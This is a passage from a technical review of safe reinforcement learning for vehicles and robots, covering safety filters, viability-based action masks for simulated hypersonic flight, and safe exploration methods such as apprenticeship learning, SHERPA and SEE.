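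Nearly all of this difference came from the speed limit. The reward contained no penalty for speeding, so adding one might have removed most of the difference. The limit that prevents collisions matters more. The unfiltered agents broke it 0.14 per cent of the time, even though the reward penalised crashes, and the filtered agents never did.

The filter's own violations occurred when limits conflicted. Dunlap and colleagues allowed it to relax every limit except the collision limit, so that it could always find a command. Only the collision limit was therefore strictly hard in the sense used here.

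The filtered agents were safer but less efficient. They changed velocity by 15.9 metres a second in total, compared with 10.9 for the others, so they used more fuel, and they took about 230 seconds longer to finish. Dunlap and colleagues tested each agent only in the configuration in which it had trained, so the filtered agents may have depended on their filter. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) tested a trained controller and filter outside simulation, on drones that imitated the motion of spacecraft.

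Results on other vehicles are similar. In her doctoral thesis, *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski (2024) combined learning with formal checks for simulated cars and ships. Her safeguarded agents typically learned at least as fast as agents whose only safety signal was the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports that a drifting car also learned faster with a filter. The filter made large corrections early in training and fewer as the agent improved, so training with a filter need not make an agent increasingly reliant on it.

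*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports an experiment that casts doubt on whether a good reward can replace a filter. The agent chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits reduce communication. Removing the filter and its penalty shortened the average wait from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds for a cart balancing a pole, and from 0.28 to 0.22 seconds for a quadrotor. Both systems also strayed much further from their targets. Because the filter and penalty were removed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

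### Keeping the filter after training

If the filter stays on in service, the agent and filter must be judged by how well they work together. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) studied this with a small quadrotor that had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The position limits were 5 per cent smaller than the figure, so the quadrotor could not follow it exactly without breaking the limits.

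Their filter plans 20 steps ahead at every step, and looks for a path that stays within the limits and ends in a region known to be safe. They used it in three ways during training:

1. The filter corrected unsafe commands before the drone executed them.
2. The agent lost reward in proportion to the square of the correction, so a slightly unsafe command cost much less than a reckless one.
3. Each episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe path.

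The researchers compared this method with plain training and with penalties for violations, running each version five times. The filtered agents broke a limit on 0.22 per cent of training steps, compared with 82.8 per cent for plain training and 67 per cent for the best penalty. The remaining violations arose because the filter could relax limits slightly when it found no other solution. When all the agents were tested with the filter on, the filtered agents scored up to 7.3 per cent more than plain ones and 2 per cent more than those trained with the best penalty. Agents trained with Dalal and colleagues' safety layer failed to learn the task.

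Agents trained with the filter reached a score of 200 out of 250 in 2.5 times fewer steps than agents trained without it, but each step took five times longer to compute. They therefore needed about twice as much computing time in simulation. The filter could still be worthwhile on a real machine, where practice is slow and risky. In a more detailed simulation, training without the filter was only 13 per cent faster per step because the simulator took most of the time.

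Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then flew the trained controllers on a real drone. The filtered agents scored up to 20 per cent more than plain agents but only 1.5 per cent more than agents trained with a violation penalty. The penalty-trained agents also flew slightly more smoothly. The filter therefore helped mainly during training.

All of the agents broke the limits once Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter, although larger penalties reduced the number of violations. The researchers therefore advise against removing it. An agent can also perform badly when a filter is added only after training. In *FAITH* (2026), which learns both the filter and the policy, the reward fell when the policy had not trained through the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and operation so that robots in a competitive game learn tactics that need few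 corrections.

These results fit Oh and colleagues' proof about ideal filters. The proof covers the policy and filter together, so it holds even if the policy depends completely on the filter. That dependence is dangerous if the filter fails in service, as Auto GCAS did in South Korea, because a policy that has learned to thrust at full power and rely on the filter to brake will keep thrusting.

### Removing the filter on purpose

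Some machines cannot easily run a filter. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, point out that a humanoid robot has little computing time to spare and noisy sensors. They therefore used a filter only in simulation, together with a reward that discouraged commands near or beyond the limit. The real robot then climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without the filter.

This is the docking study's filter-and-penalty configuration, applied to a much more complicated machine. Yang and colleagues prove that their filter nearly preserves safety in a simplified model when the simulation's time steps are short. The proof covers only motion under the filter's control, so the evidence that the robot stays safe afterwards comes only from tests.

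## Simulated hypersonic flight: removing unsafe actions before learning

The filters in the docking study checked each command as the agent issued it. An engineer with a good model of the machine can instead list the safe actions for every state in advance and let the learner choose only from that list. In *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, Rastgoftar (2026) applies this method to a simulated vehicle that flies at about eight times the speed of sound. He argues that a reward alone often cannot prevent unsafe behaviour during learning, so designers should enforce hard constraints independently of the reward. The argument is plausible, but his experiment provides little evidence for it, and the safety guarantee depends on details of the grid that he does not report.

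### Five hard constraints and six soft ones

The model describes flight in a vertical plane using four states: altitude, speed, mass and flight-path angle (the angle between the direction of travel and the horizontal). The controller sets the throttle and the angle of attack, the angle at which the vehicle meets the oncoming air, which determines its lift. The aim is to cruise level at 35,000 metres and 2,500 metres a second, or about Mach 8. The vehicle weighs 12 tonnes at the start and gets lighter as it burns fuel.

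The five hard constraints are:

- The dynamic pressure, $\tfrac12\rho V^2$, must stay below a maximum. Here $\rho$ is the air density and $V$ the speed.
- The load factor, which is lift divided by weight, must stay below a maximum in either direction.
- The heating rate, which the model treats as proportional to $\sqrt{\rho}\,V^3$, must stay below a maximum.
- The Mach number must not exceed 15.
- The Mach number must not fall below 4.

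Breaking any of these counts as physical failure and ends the episode. The Mach limits come from the engine, which in this model gives no thrust outside that range. A vehicle that falls below Mach 4 can therefore regain speed only by descending.

The six soft constraints are lower and upper limits on altitude, speed and flight-path angle. In practice, Rastgoftar replaces them with a "safety box" that extends 8,000 metres, 800 metres a second and 5 degrees on either side of the cruise values. The vehicle may leave the box, but the reward then changes to favour returning.

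The box has to be a soft constraint because the controller must be able to recover from outside it. If the constraint were hard, a vehicle far outside the box would have no permitted action. Leaving the box also does no damage in itself, so the learner can safely learn from penalties to stay inside.

However, staying in the box does not guarantee that the hard constraints hold. With the paper's model of the atmosphere, the dynamic pressure is about 26 kilopascals at the centre of the box and 157 at the corner with the lowest altitude and highest speed. Rastgoftar gives no values for the pressure, load and heating limits, so a reader cannot tell whether the whole box satisfies those limits.

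The hard constraints also create irrecoverable states, as the ground does for a diving fighter. At 2,500 metres a second, a vehicle descending at 5 degrees that pulls up with lift equal to twice its weight takes about 22 seconds to level out and loses about 2,400 metres of altitude. If it starts near 35,000 metres, the air is about 46 per cent denser where it levels out, so at constant speed the dynamic pressure also rises by about 46 per cent. The vehicle will therefore exceed the pressure limit if it begins the pull-up at more than about 68 per cent of that limit, unless it can slow down or pull up harder.

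### Pruning a small grid

A cart rolling towards a wall shows how a computer can find such states. The cart is $d$ cells from the wall and has a speed of $v$ cells per step. At each step it raises its speed by one, lowers it by one or keeps it the same, and then moves. It may stop at the wall, where $d=0$, but it crashes if a move would take it further.

At $d=2$ and $v=3$, the cart can brake to a speed of 2 and roll up to the wall without touching it. A one-step lookahead check therefore allows this action. But the cart is then at the wall with a speed of 2, so even if it brakes again, it moves one more cell and crashes.

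The pruning algorithm removes states like this one:

1. Start with all states that break no hard constraint.
2. Go through the remaining states and remove each one from which no action leads to another remaining state.
3. Repeat the second step until it removes nothing.

The table gives the smallest distance that survives at each speed.

| Speed | Before pruning | After one pass | After two passes | After three passes |
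|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The first pass removes the states from which the cart must crash on its next move. The state with $d=2$ and $v=3$ survives this pass, but the second pass removes it because the state it leads to has gone. A fourth pass changes nothing at these speeds. A cart that brakes at every step travels $(v-1)+(v-2)+\dots+1$ cells before it stops, so the surviving states are those with

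$$d\ge\frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

This is the cart's viable set. The action mask permits an action if it leads to a state in this set. When the cart is moving at a speed of 3 and is 3 cells from the wall, it may only brake. At 6 cells it may also hold its speed, and at 10 it may also accelerate.

### The mask for the hypersonic vehicle

Rastgoftar divides the four-dimensional state space into about 10,000 cells and chooses one representative point in each. The controller has 20 actions, each combining one of five angles of attack from 3 to 15 degrees with one of four throttle settings from 25 to 100 per cent. For each cell and action, the method simulates one time step from the representative point and records which cell the vehicle enters and whether the hard constraints hold there. It then prunes the cells as in the cart example. Every surviving cell has at least one permitted action, but cells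 near a limit have fewer than cells in the middle of the permitted region.

Having only 20 actions makes the viable set smaller. The model allows angles of attack down to −5 degrees and a closed throttle, but none of the 20 actions uses either. The pruning therefore errs on the safe side, rejecting states that the vehicle could escape only by lowering its nose further or shutting off its engine.

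The paper is inconsistent about which cells the pruning removes. The formal definition keeps a cell if the vehicle can stay within the hard constraints indefinitely. In the description of the simulation, however, the pruning removes cells from which the vehicle cannot reach a "designated goal set", which is a stricter test. It would remove a cell from which the vehicle could keep flying safely but never reach the goal set, while the formal definition would keep that cell.

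### Why the learning update also needs the mask

The controller learns by Q-learning, which keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$. Each is an estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well afterwards. After a step that earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the algorithm adjusts the estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\Bigl(r+\gamma\max_{a'\in A_{\text{mask}}(s')}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Bigr)$$

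Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $A_{\text{mask}}(s')$ the set of actions permitted in the next state. The learner usually takes the permitted action with the highest value and sometimes a random permitted one. Both selection methods favor actions close to the previous command to avoid abrupt changes in the controls.

The mask must apply to the update as well as to the choice of action. Suppose every value in the table starts at zero, and the next state's two permitted actions now have values of −30 and −40. The learner never tries the forbidden actions, so their values stay at zero. With a reward of −5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the masked update moves the estimate towards $-5+0.9\times(-30)=-32$. An unmasked update would use a forbidden action's zero as the best available value and move the estimate towards −5.

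Most rewards in this task are negative, so an unmasked update would overvalue every state that has a forbidden action. These states are mostly near the hard limits, so the learner would tend to fly towards those limits. The mask would still block the unsafe actions, but the learner would end up in states with few allowed actions.

*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020) gives a small example of how a learner can lose reward by applying the safety check only when it acts. One route leads to a reward of 3 but passes through an unsafe state. The learner starts along this route, has to turn off at the last moment, and earns 1. A learner that also masks its updates finds out early that it can't use that route, and takes another worth 2. Cai and colleagues' guarded backup serves the same purpose as masking the updates.

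Rastgoftar's update still makes a milder version of this error, because it assumes that the learner can take any permitted action next. The learner mostly chooses among the neighbours of its last command, so going from 25 per cent throttle to full throttle can take three steps. The values are therefore somewhat too high. This affects only performance, because the mask permits every action the learner can choose.

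Experiments on games suggest that masks also make learning easier than penalties do. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020), masks kept working as the number of invalid actions grew, while agents penalized for each invalid action sometimes struggled to find even their first reward. The masked agents still behaved usefully after the researchers removed the mask, unlike many of the filter-trained docking agents. But an invalid move in a game does no damage, so these results are evidence about learning speed, not safety.

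*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies one reason for the difference. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so when it learns to avoid an action in states where the action is invalid, it can also become much less likely to choose that action in unvisited states where it is valid. For example, a network that learned from penalties to avoid full throttle near Mach 15 might not try it near Mach 4, where the vehicle needs it most. Designers can counter this by rewarding varied behaviour, but that slows learning. A mask avoids the problem because the network never has to learn which actions are invalid. Rastgoftar's table has a separate entry for each state and action, so it would not have this problem, but a larger version of his task would probably need a network.

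### A single recovery flight

Rastgoftar reports one flight by the trained controller. The vehicle starts with its altitude and speed inside the safety box but its flight-path angle outside it. It levels out, enters the box and settles near the cruise condition without breaking a hard constraint.

This shows that the controller can recover from one starting state. Rastgoftar did not train a learner with penalties for comparison, so it is unclear whether a penalty would have done worse. He also gives no count of violations during training, although safety during training is the main benefit he claims for the mask.

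During training, a vehicle that violates a hard constraint restarts from a safe state near the cruise condition. This rule would never apply if the mask worked perfectly. It may be only a precaution, but counting how often it was used would have tested the guarantee directly.

The reward kept the vehicle inside the box. The mask does not enforce the box and would have let the vehicle leave it, yet Rastgoftar also says that the vehicle's staying inside demonstrates the invariance that the mask provides.

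That reward needed a good deal of tuning by hand. Let $D$ be the distance from the cruise condition, measured so that the edge of the box in any one direction is at 1. Outside the box, the reward for a step from $D_k$ to $D_{k+1}$ is

$$-50-25\,D_k-10\cdot\mathbf 1[D_{k+1}>D_k]+150\,\max(0,\,D_k-D_{k+1})$$

minus small charges for using and changing the controls. The weights depend on one another in ways that are easy to get wrong. Moving 0.1 closer earns 15, and moving 0.1 away again costs only 10, so the last two terms on their own would reward the vehicle for going back and forth. The first two terms prevent this because they make every step outside the box expensive. If the last term also deducted 150 per unit for moving away, there would be nothing to gain from going back and forth in the first place.

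Inside the box, the penalty for being 8,000 metres off the target altitude is 2.56 per step, the same as for being 800 metres a second off the target speed. The penalty for being 5 degrees off in flight-path angle is only 0.0003, because the angle is measured in radians. The weight may have been meant for degrees, which would make the penalty 1. As published, the reward gives the controller almost no direct incentive to fly level once it is in the box. An advantage of Rastgoftar's design is that this mistake, if it is one, cannot make the vehicle break a hard constraint, because the mask does not depend on the reward.

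The benefit of trial and error is less clear in this experiment. To build the mask, the method simulates all 20 actions in all 10,000 cells, which takes about 200,000 short simulations. Those results and the known reward are enough to calculate the best policy for the grid directly. Learning becomes useful when the real vehicle differs from the model, but then the mask is wrong too. If the air were 10 per cent denser than the model assumes, the dynamic pressure would be 10 per cent higher in every state. A mask with a safety margin could allow for an error of known size while the learner improved the vehicle's performance using the actions the mask still allowed. Rastgoftar's mask has no such margin, his simulation includes no disturbances, and he leaves uncertainty to future work.

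### Safety between the grid points

Even with a perfect model, the mask is certain to be right only at each cell's representative point. Dividing each state variable into ten intervals would give the 10,000 cells. If the altitude intervals covered 20,000 to 60,000 metres, the range of the paper's engine tables, each cell would be 4,000 metres deep. Near the cruise altitude, the dynamic pressure is about 37 per cent higher at the bottom of such a cell than in the middle. The vehicle could therefore exceed the limit while the representative point was well within it.

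Short time steps can also keep the pruning from removing unsafe cells. In a descent at 5 degrees, the vehicle would need about nine seconds to get from the middle of this cell to its lower edge. If the time step is shorter than that, the simulated vehicle may still be in the same cell when the step ends. The cell then counts as its own safe successor, and the pruning never removes it. In flight, the vehicle does reach the edge, and the cell below may have no permitted action. Rastgoftar gives neither the time step nor the size of the cells, so it is impossible to tell how much this affects his mask.

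In the cart example, such an error can cause a crash. Suppose an engineer merges the distances from 0 to 10 into one cell and represents it by a distance of 5. A cart that holds a speed of 3 moves from 5 to 2, which is in the same cell, so the mask permits holding that speed anywhere in the cell. But a cart at a distance of 2 hits the wall if it holds that speed.

The remedy is to check the whole cell. At a speed of 3, this cell contains the distances 0, 1 and 2, from which no action can stop the cart in time, so the pruning has to remove the entire cell. That makes the mask safe but also rules out eight distances from which the cart could have stopped, and smaller cells would rule out fewer of these.

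*Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) develops a method of this kind for model racing cars about 10 centimetres long. Liniger and Lygeros assume that two states a distance $r$ apart are at most $Lr$ apart after the same action, where $L$ is a known constant. To account for grid error, their algorithm allows the outcome of every action to shift by up to $Lr$. A grid point survives only if, for every possible shift, some action still leads to a surviving cell. Every state in the cell around a surviving point then has a safe action. They also reject actions that would take the car off the track and back on within one time step. Rastgoftar checks only the end of each step, so that method would miss a similar brief violation.

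The extra caution made pruning take about nine times as long. The planning model had four dimensions, as Rastgoftar's does. On a grid of 65 million points, the cautious version took 44 hours and the ordinary version took 5. On a grid of 157 million points, they took 110 and 12 hours. For one difficult arrangement of obstacles, the cautious version found no safe states, although a car using the ordinary version drove around them.

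On the real cars, the two versions were about equally safe. In 200 seconds of driving, Liniger and Lygeros counted 42 violations with the ordinary version and 46 with the cautious one. They attribute most of the violations to differences between the cars and the model, which a margin for grid error does not cover.

More recent methods use small cells only where they are needed. In *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) calculate an upper and a lower bound on how safe each cell is. The bounds classify each cell as entirely safe, entirely unsafe or undecided, and the algorithm splits only the undecided cells. They then simulated a simple vehicle from a random point in each of nearly a million cells that the algorithm had certified, and every run reached its target without a collision. A similar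 test on Rastgoftar's grid would show how often his mask fails between the representative points.

*Uppaal Coshy* (2025) describes a tool that computes masks on grids, with a proof that a mask safe for the cells is also safe for the continuous system. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) reduces the number of cells by changing the coordinates. For the cart, replacing $d$ with $d-v(v-1)/2$ would put the boundary of the viable set at zero for every speed, so a single line would separate the safe states from the others.

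### More than a few dimensions

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Halving the width of the cells in all four dimensions turns Rastgoftar's 10,000 cells into 160,000. A model that also included the vehicle's pitch angle and pitch rate would have six state variables, which would require a million cells with ten divisions per variable and 64 million with twenty. Tabbara and colleagues' method classified between 88 and 98 per cent of the state space for systems with two to four dimensions. With five dimensions, it ran out of memory on an 18-gigabyte laptop after classifying 11.5 per cent.

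Neural networks can handle more dimensions because they estimate how safe a state is without storing a value for every grid cell. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) calculates such estimates for a simulated quadrotor that has a 13-dimensional state and must fly through a gate. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), researchers have used learned safety estimates for walking robots, driving and fixed-wing aircraft manoeuvres, and a study in progress uses one to prevent stalls in a detailed flight simulator.

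These estimates lack the guarantee that makes a mask attractive. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) warns that errors in the network can put unsafe states in the learned safe set. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) found this in tests on a simulated ten-dimensional quadrotor. Two existing methods accepted almost every safe state, but they also accepted states from which their own safety controllers then crashed. The paper's own method crashed least often, partly because it rejects states when the arrangement of obstacles is unfamiliar. *ConDR* (2026) also trains its network to be conservative. On a 13-dimensional quadrotor, its filter intervened in 1.4 per cent of steps, compared with 0.6 per cent for an established method.

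Training cautiously makes errors less likely but does not rule them out. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) instead computes a formal bound on the network's error over the whole region of interest. An engineer can then shrink the learned safe set enough to exclude every unsafe state.

Another option is to learn a recovery manoeuvre and accept only the states from which it works, much as Auto GCAS does with its fixed 5 g pull-up. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on a vehicle simple enough for a grid calculation to approximate its viable set. The learned manoeuvre worked from 98 per cent of the grid points that the calculation had found to be safe. This comparison would not be available for a vehicle with more state variables, so an engineer could check that the accepted states were safe but not how many safe states the method had rejected.

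## A model helicopter: exploring when the dynamics are unknown

Rastgoftar could prune his grid because his model predicted the result of every action. A learner that must build its model from data can collect that data safely only inside the viable set, but it needs the model to calculate the set.

Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that no textbook model accurately predicts a radio-controlled helicopter's motion from its dimensions and specifications, so engineers have to learn part of the model from flight data. Collecting that data is dangerous even for an expert. The first crash in this line of research happened when a human pilot moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges to find the helicopter's limits, and the rotor head came apart in mid-air.

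Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) prove in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that once a learner has found the largest safe region its model allows, it can enlarge that region only by making the model more certain about states outside it. The learner's data come from inside the region, so before the first flight an engineer has to supply an assumption that connects those data to the states outside, such as a limit on how quickly the helicopter's behaviour changes from one state to the next.

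### A pilot's demonstrations instead of exploration

Standard methods for learning an unknown system explore deliberately. E³, an algorithm by Kearns and Singh, steers towards states that its model predicts poorly until the model is accurate everywhere it can reach. On a helicopter, those states include many that lead to a crash. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a learner can skip this stage if a human pilot first demonstrates the task. Their method is a loop:

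1. The pilot flies the task several times while a computer records the states and commands.
2. The computer fits a model to all the flights recorded so far.
3. A learning algorithm finds the policy that earns the most reward in the model.
4. The helicopter flies that policy. If it does about as well as the pilot, the loop ends. Otherwise, the computer adds the new flights to the data and returns to step 2.

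Every policy the helicopter flies is therefore the best attempt at the task so far, and none seeks out unfamiliar states for their own sake. Abbeel and Ng report that they had flown dozens of policies and that none ever jerked the helicopter back and forth as the pilot had.

The loop works because a failed flight reveals where the model is wrong. The demonstrations make the model accurate wherever the pilot usually flies, so it predicts the pilot's reward correctly. In the model, the new policy does at least as well as the pilot's, since the algorithm could have chosen the pilot's policy. If the new policy does much worse in the air, the model must have overestimated its reward, and the flight must have passed through states that the model predicts badly. The data from those states improve the model, and this can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate enough.

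The proof depends on a bound on the difference between predicted and actual reward:

$$|U_M(\pi)-U_{\hat M}(\pi)|\le H^2\varepsilon R_{\max}+\eta H R_{\max}$$

Here $U_M(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ on the real machine, and $U_{\hat M}(\pi)$ is the same quantity in the model. A flight lasts $H$ steps, each with a reward of at most $R_{\max}$. The model's error is at most $\varepsilon$ on a set of familiar states and actions, and $\eta$ is the probability that a flight leaves this set.

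### What the demonstration guarantee leaves out

Abbeel and Ng prove that, with high probability, the loop ends with a policy whose expected reward falls short of the pilot's by no more than a chosen amount. Like a budget on average cost, this guarantee permits an occasional crash. The proof also doesn't limit how badly the helicopter can be damaged during the failed flights used to correct the model.

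The guarantee assumes either a finite number of states or a next state that depends linearly on known features of the present one, plus random noise. For a small problem with 100 states, 10 actions and flights of 100 steps, the formula in the proof requires more than $10^{19}$ demonstrations to come within 10 per cent of the maximum reward at 95 per cent confidence. That number is too large for planning a flight test, but the formula is useful for showing how the requirement grows. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) notes that the required number grows with the inverse cube of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes eight times as many demonstrations.

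Real helicopters needed far less data. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) used the loop to teach a six-kilogram helicopter four aerobatic manoeuvres, and never needed more than three rounds. For flips and rolls, five minutes of data were enough, recorded while the pilot moved each control back and forth at varying speeds. All of these data came from upright flight because the sensors worked less well upside down. The model could still predict inverted flight, which is more dangerous, because it described forces relative to the helicopter's body and treated gravity separately.

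Safety also depended partly on people. The researchers tried to learn weights for the reward's 24 terms from the pilot's flights. The algorithm's intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly, so the researchers adjusted them by hand. Early controllers also switched rapidly between high and low commands on the real helicopter, until the researchers added a penalty for changing the controls. A reward penalty worked well here because the fault was visible and the helicopter survived it.

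Abbeel, Coates and Ng later started from 20 minutes of general flight data and about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre. Their basic model's predictions of vertical acceleration were sometimes off by as much as 3 g in aggressive flight, so they used the demonstrations to correct the model at each point of the manoeuvre. In one aerobatic display, adding data from computer-controlled flights reduced the typical position error from 3.29 to 1.75 metres. They concede that the 2005 guarantee assumes the model can match the real dynamics exactly, which is "highly unlikely to hold true" for a helicopter.

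They also taught the helicopter autorotation, an emergency landing without engine power. As the helicopter falls, air flowing up through the rotor keeps it spinning, and the helicopter uses the rotor's stored energy to stop just above the ground. A learner exploring at random would probably destroy many helicopters before finding this sequence, but the pilot could demonstrate it. The computer landed safely in all 25 attempts, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 11 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

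The loop's main weakness is that it corrects only the model's overoptimistic errors. If the model wrongly predicts that a manoeuvre will fail, the learner never tries it and so never discovers the error. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) found a related problem on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state. The loop improved the first policy but then brought no further gains, while a method that collected expert flights in every round did better. *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a short comment on the 2005 paper, raises the further concern that the method builds an approximate policy on top of an approximate model.

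### Exploring only where the learner can return

Many exploration methods assume that every state is reachable from every other state, so that no mistake is permanent. A crashed helicopter violates this assumption. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) let the learner explore deliberately but restrict the policies it may use. They start from a belief about the dynamics, meaning a probability for each possible model, and accept an exploration policy only if, averaged over that belief, the learner can return to its starting point with at least a chosen probability.

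Suppose a planetary rover at the rim of a crater estimates a 90 per cent probability that it could climb back out. If the required probability is 99 per cent, the rover must not descend, but it may drive along the rim and observe the slope from other angles. If these observations raise the estimate to 99.5 per cent, the descent becomes acceptable.

This requirement is stricter than viability. A rover on a flat crater floor may be able to drive around safely for ever, so its state is viable, but it fails the stricter requirement if it cannot climb out. The requirement keeps the rest of the terrain available for learning, but it also rules out useful irreversible steps. A helicopter that cannot restart its engine in flight cannot return to a hover after switching it off, so the requirement would forbid practising autorotation.

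Moldovan and Abbeel prove that finding the best policy under this requirement is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their algorithm searches a smaller set of policies that all meet the requirement and favours those that visit unfamiliar states. In experiments that included simulated exploration of Martian terrain, it explored better than classical methods, partly because a learner that gets stuck stops learning.

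The required probability is a soft constraint, and even a small risk accumulates over many excursions, as it did for the autopilot's shortcut. The calculated probability is also only as accurate as the initial belief. If that belief assigns no probability to loose sand, the rover may calculate a 99.5 per cent chance of returning from a crater that it can never leave.

### SHERPA: finding a way back before acting

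*Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues, 2018) replaces the belief with fixed bounds. It introduces SHERPA (Safety Handling Exploration with Risk Perception Algorithm), which assumes that the true dynamics lie within a known range and that the machine can sense fatal states within a limited distance.

When the learner proposes an action, SHERPA calculates every state the action could lead to under the bounds. It then searches for a backup, a single sequence of commands that would take the machine from any of those states to somewhere near a state it has already visited, without passing through any state that might be fatal. If the search succeeds, the machine executes the action and stores the backup. If the search fails, the learner must propose another action. When no proposal passes, the machine follows the backup it stored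 earlier.

For example, suppose a drone is 8 metres above the ground and descending at 4 metres a second. Full thrust slows the descent by somewhere between 2 and 4 metres a second every second. The learner proposes to continue for another half second, which would bring the drone down to 6 metres. From there, full thrust would stop the descent within 4 metres in the worst case, and the drone could climb back to where it hovered before, so SHERPA accepts. Half a second later, the learner proposes the same again. This would bring the drone down to 4 metres, and it might need all 4 to stop, so SHERPA rejects the proposal and the drone pulls up. If the thrust is at the top of its range, the drone would have needed only 2 metres to stop, so the uncertainty kept it from using the other 2.

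The sensor's range also limits how fast the drone may descend. If the drone can detect the ground only from 5 metres away, it must always be able to stop within 5 metres. With a worst-case deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it may not descend faster than about 4.5 metres per second, even when the ground is far below.

Auto GCAS checks a recovery in a similar way, but it always uses the same manoeuvre and has a good model of the aircraft. SHERPA has to find a manoeuvre that works for every model within the bounds. On machines with slow or complex dynamics, the range of predicted states may grow so quickly that no backup works for all of them.

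Mannucci and colleagues tested SHERPA on a simplified simulated quadrotor, which avoided the dangerous states. For an aircraft altitude-control task, they used OptiSHERPA, a second version meant for dynamics that the basic algorithm cannot handle. OptiSHERPA uses measures of safety to choose what to do, so it works on more machines, but the option it ranks best may not be safe. Both tests were simulations, so neither shows how easily an engineer could establish the bounds for a real aircraft.

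### Expanding a safe zone step by step

SHERPA searches for one safe path at a time, whereas safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), a method by Yang and colleagues, calculates a whole safe zone and enlarges it as data arrive. The zone consists of state-action pairs that keep the machine viable under every outcome the model allows.

SEE alternates between two calculations. The first finds the largest such zone under the current model, much like pruning a grid but assuming the worst possible outcome of each action. The learner then explores this zone and records what its actions do. The second calculation removes from the model any outcomes that contradict the data. It also assumes that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the results of two state-action pairs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the pairs.

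One round can be illustrated with a drone $x$ metres from its landing pad and a fence 20 metres from the pad. In each step the drone can fly up to 1 metre back towards the pad, while wind carries it outward. Within 5 metres of the pad, the learner has measured the wind at 0.5 metres per step. Further out, the learner has only bounds on the wind, from 0 to 2 metres per step. In the worst case, the drone would drift outward by 1 metre per step even when flying back at full speed, and would eventually hit the fence. The first safe zone therefore ends at 5 metres.

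Now suppose that $L=1.1$. Flying back at full speed from 5 metres takes the drone to 4.5 metres. The same command from a position $x$ further out can leave it no further away than

$$4.5+1.1\,(x-5)$$

The drone can hold its position or return if this is at most $x$, which is true up to $x=10$. The safe zone therefore grows from 5 to 10 metres before the drone has flown there. If it then measures the same wind at 10 metres, the next round extends the zone to 15 metres, and the round after that extends it to the fence.

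A more cautious value of $L$ slows this down. With $L=1.5$, each round adds 1 metre, so reaching the fence takes 15 rounds. With $L=2$, each round adds half a metre, so a program that stores positions 1 metre apart would have no new position to add, and exploration would stop at 5 metres.

Yang and colleagues found a similar threshold in a simulation of an object whose controller changes its speed. The position, speed and command were all whole numbers. The table gives the share of the true largest safe zone that SEE found for different values of $L$.

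| Assumed $L$ | Share of the safe zone found | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 (true value) | 100% | 8 |
| 1.90 | 100% | 10 |
| 2.00 | 1.1% | 2 |
| 2.50 | 0.8% | 1 |

Overestimating $L$ by 10 per cent added only two rounds, but overestimating it by about 15 per cent stopped nearly all exploration. The starting region mattered just as much. In these runs, SEE started with the exact dynamics in a small area around the object's resting point. Without them, it found only 0.04 per cent of the safe zone.

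On a pendulum, SEE found 52 per cent of the safe zone with the standard settings, and 9 per cent when $L$ was 4 instead of 3. In a third task, steering a vehicle around an obstacle, it found 96 per cent, although the starting region was not known exactly. It broke no constraints in any task.

The absence of violations is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers built the initial model by drawing a ball around the true next state, so the model always included that state, and the proof already rules out violations under that condition. An engineer with a real machine would have to find such a model without knowing the true next state. The method also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which would not be true in gusts.

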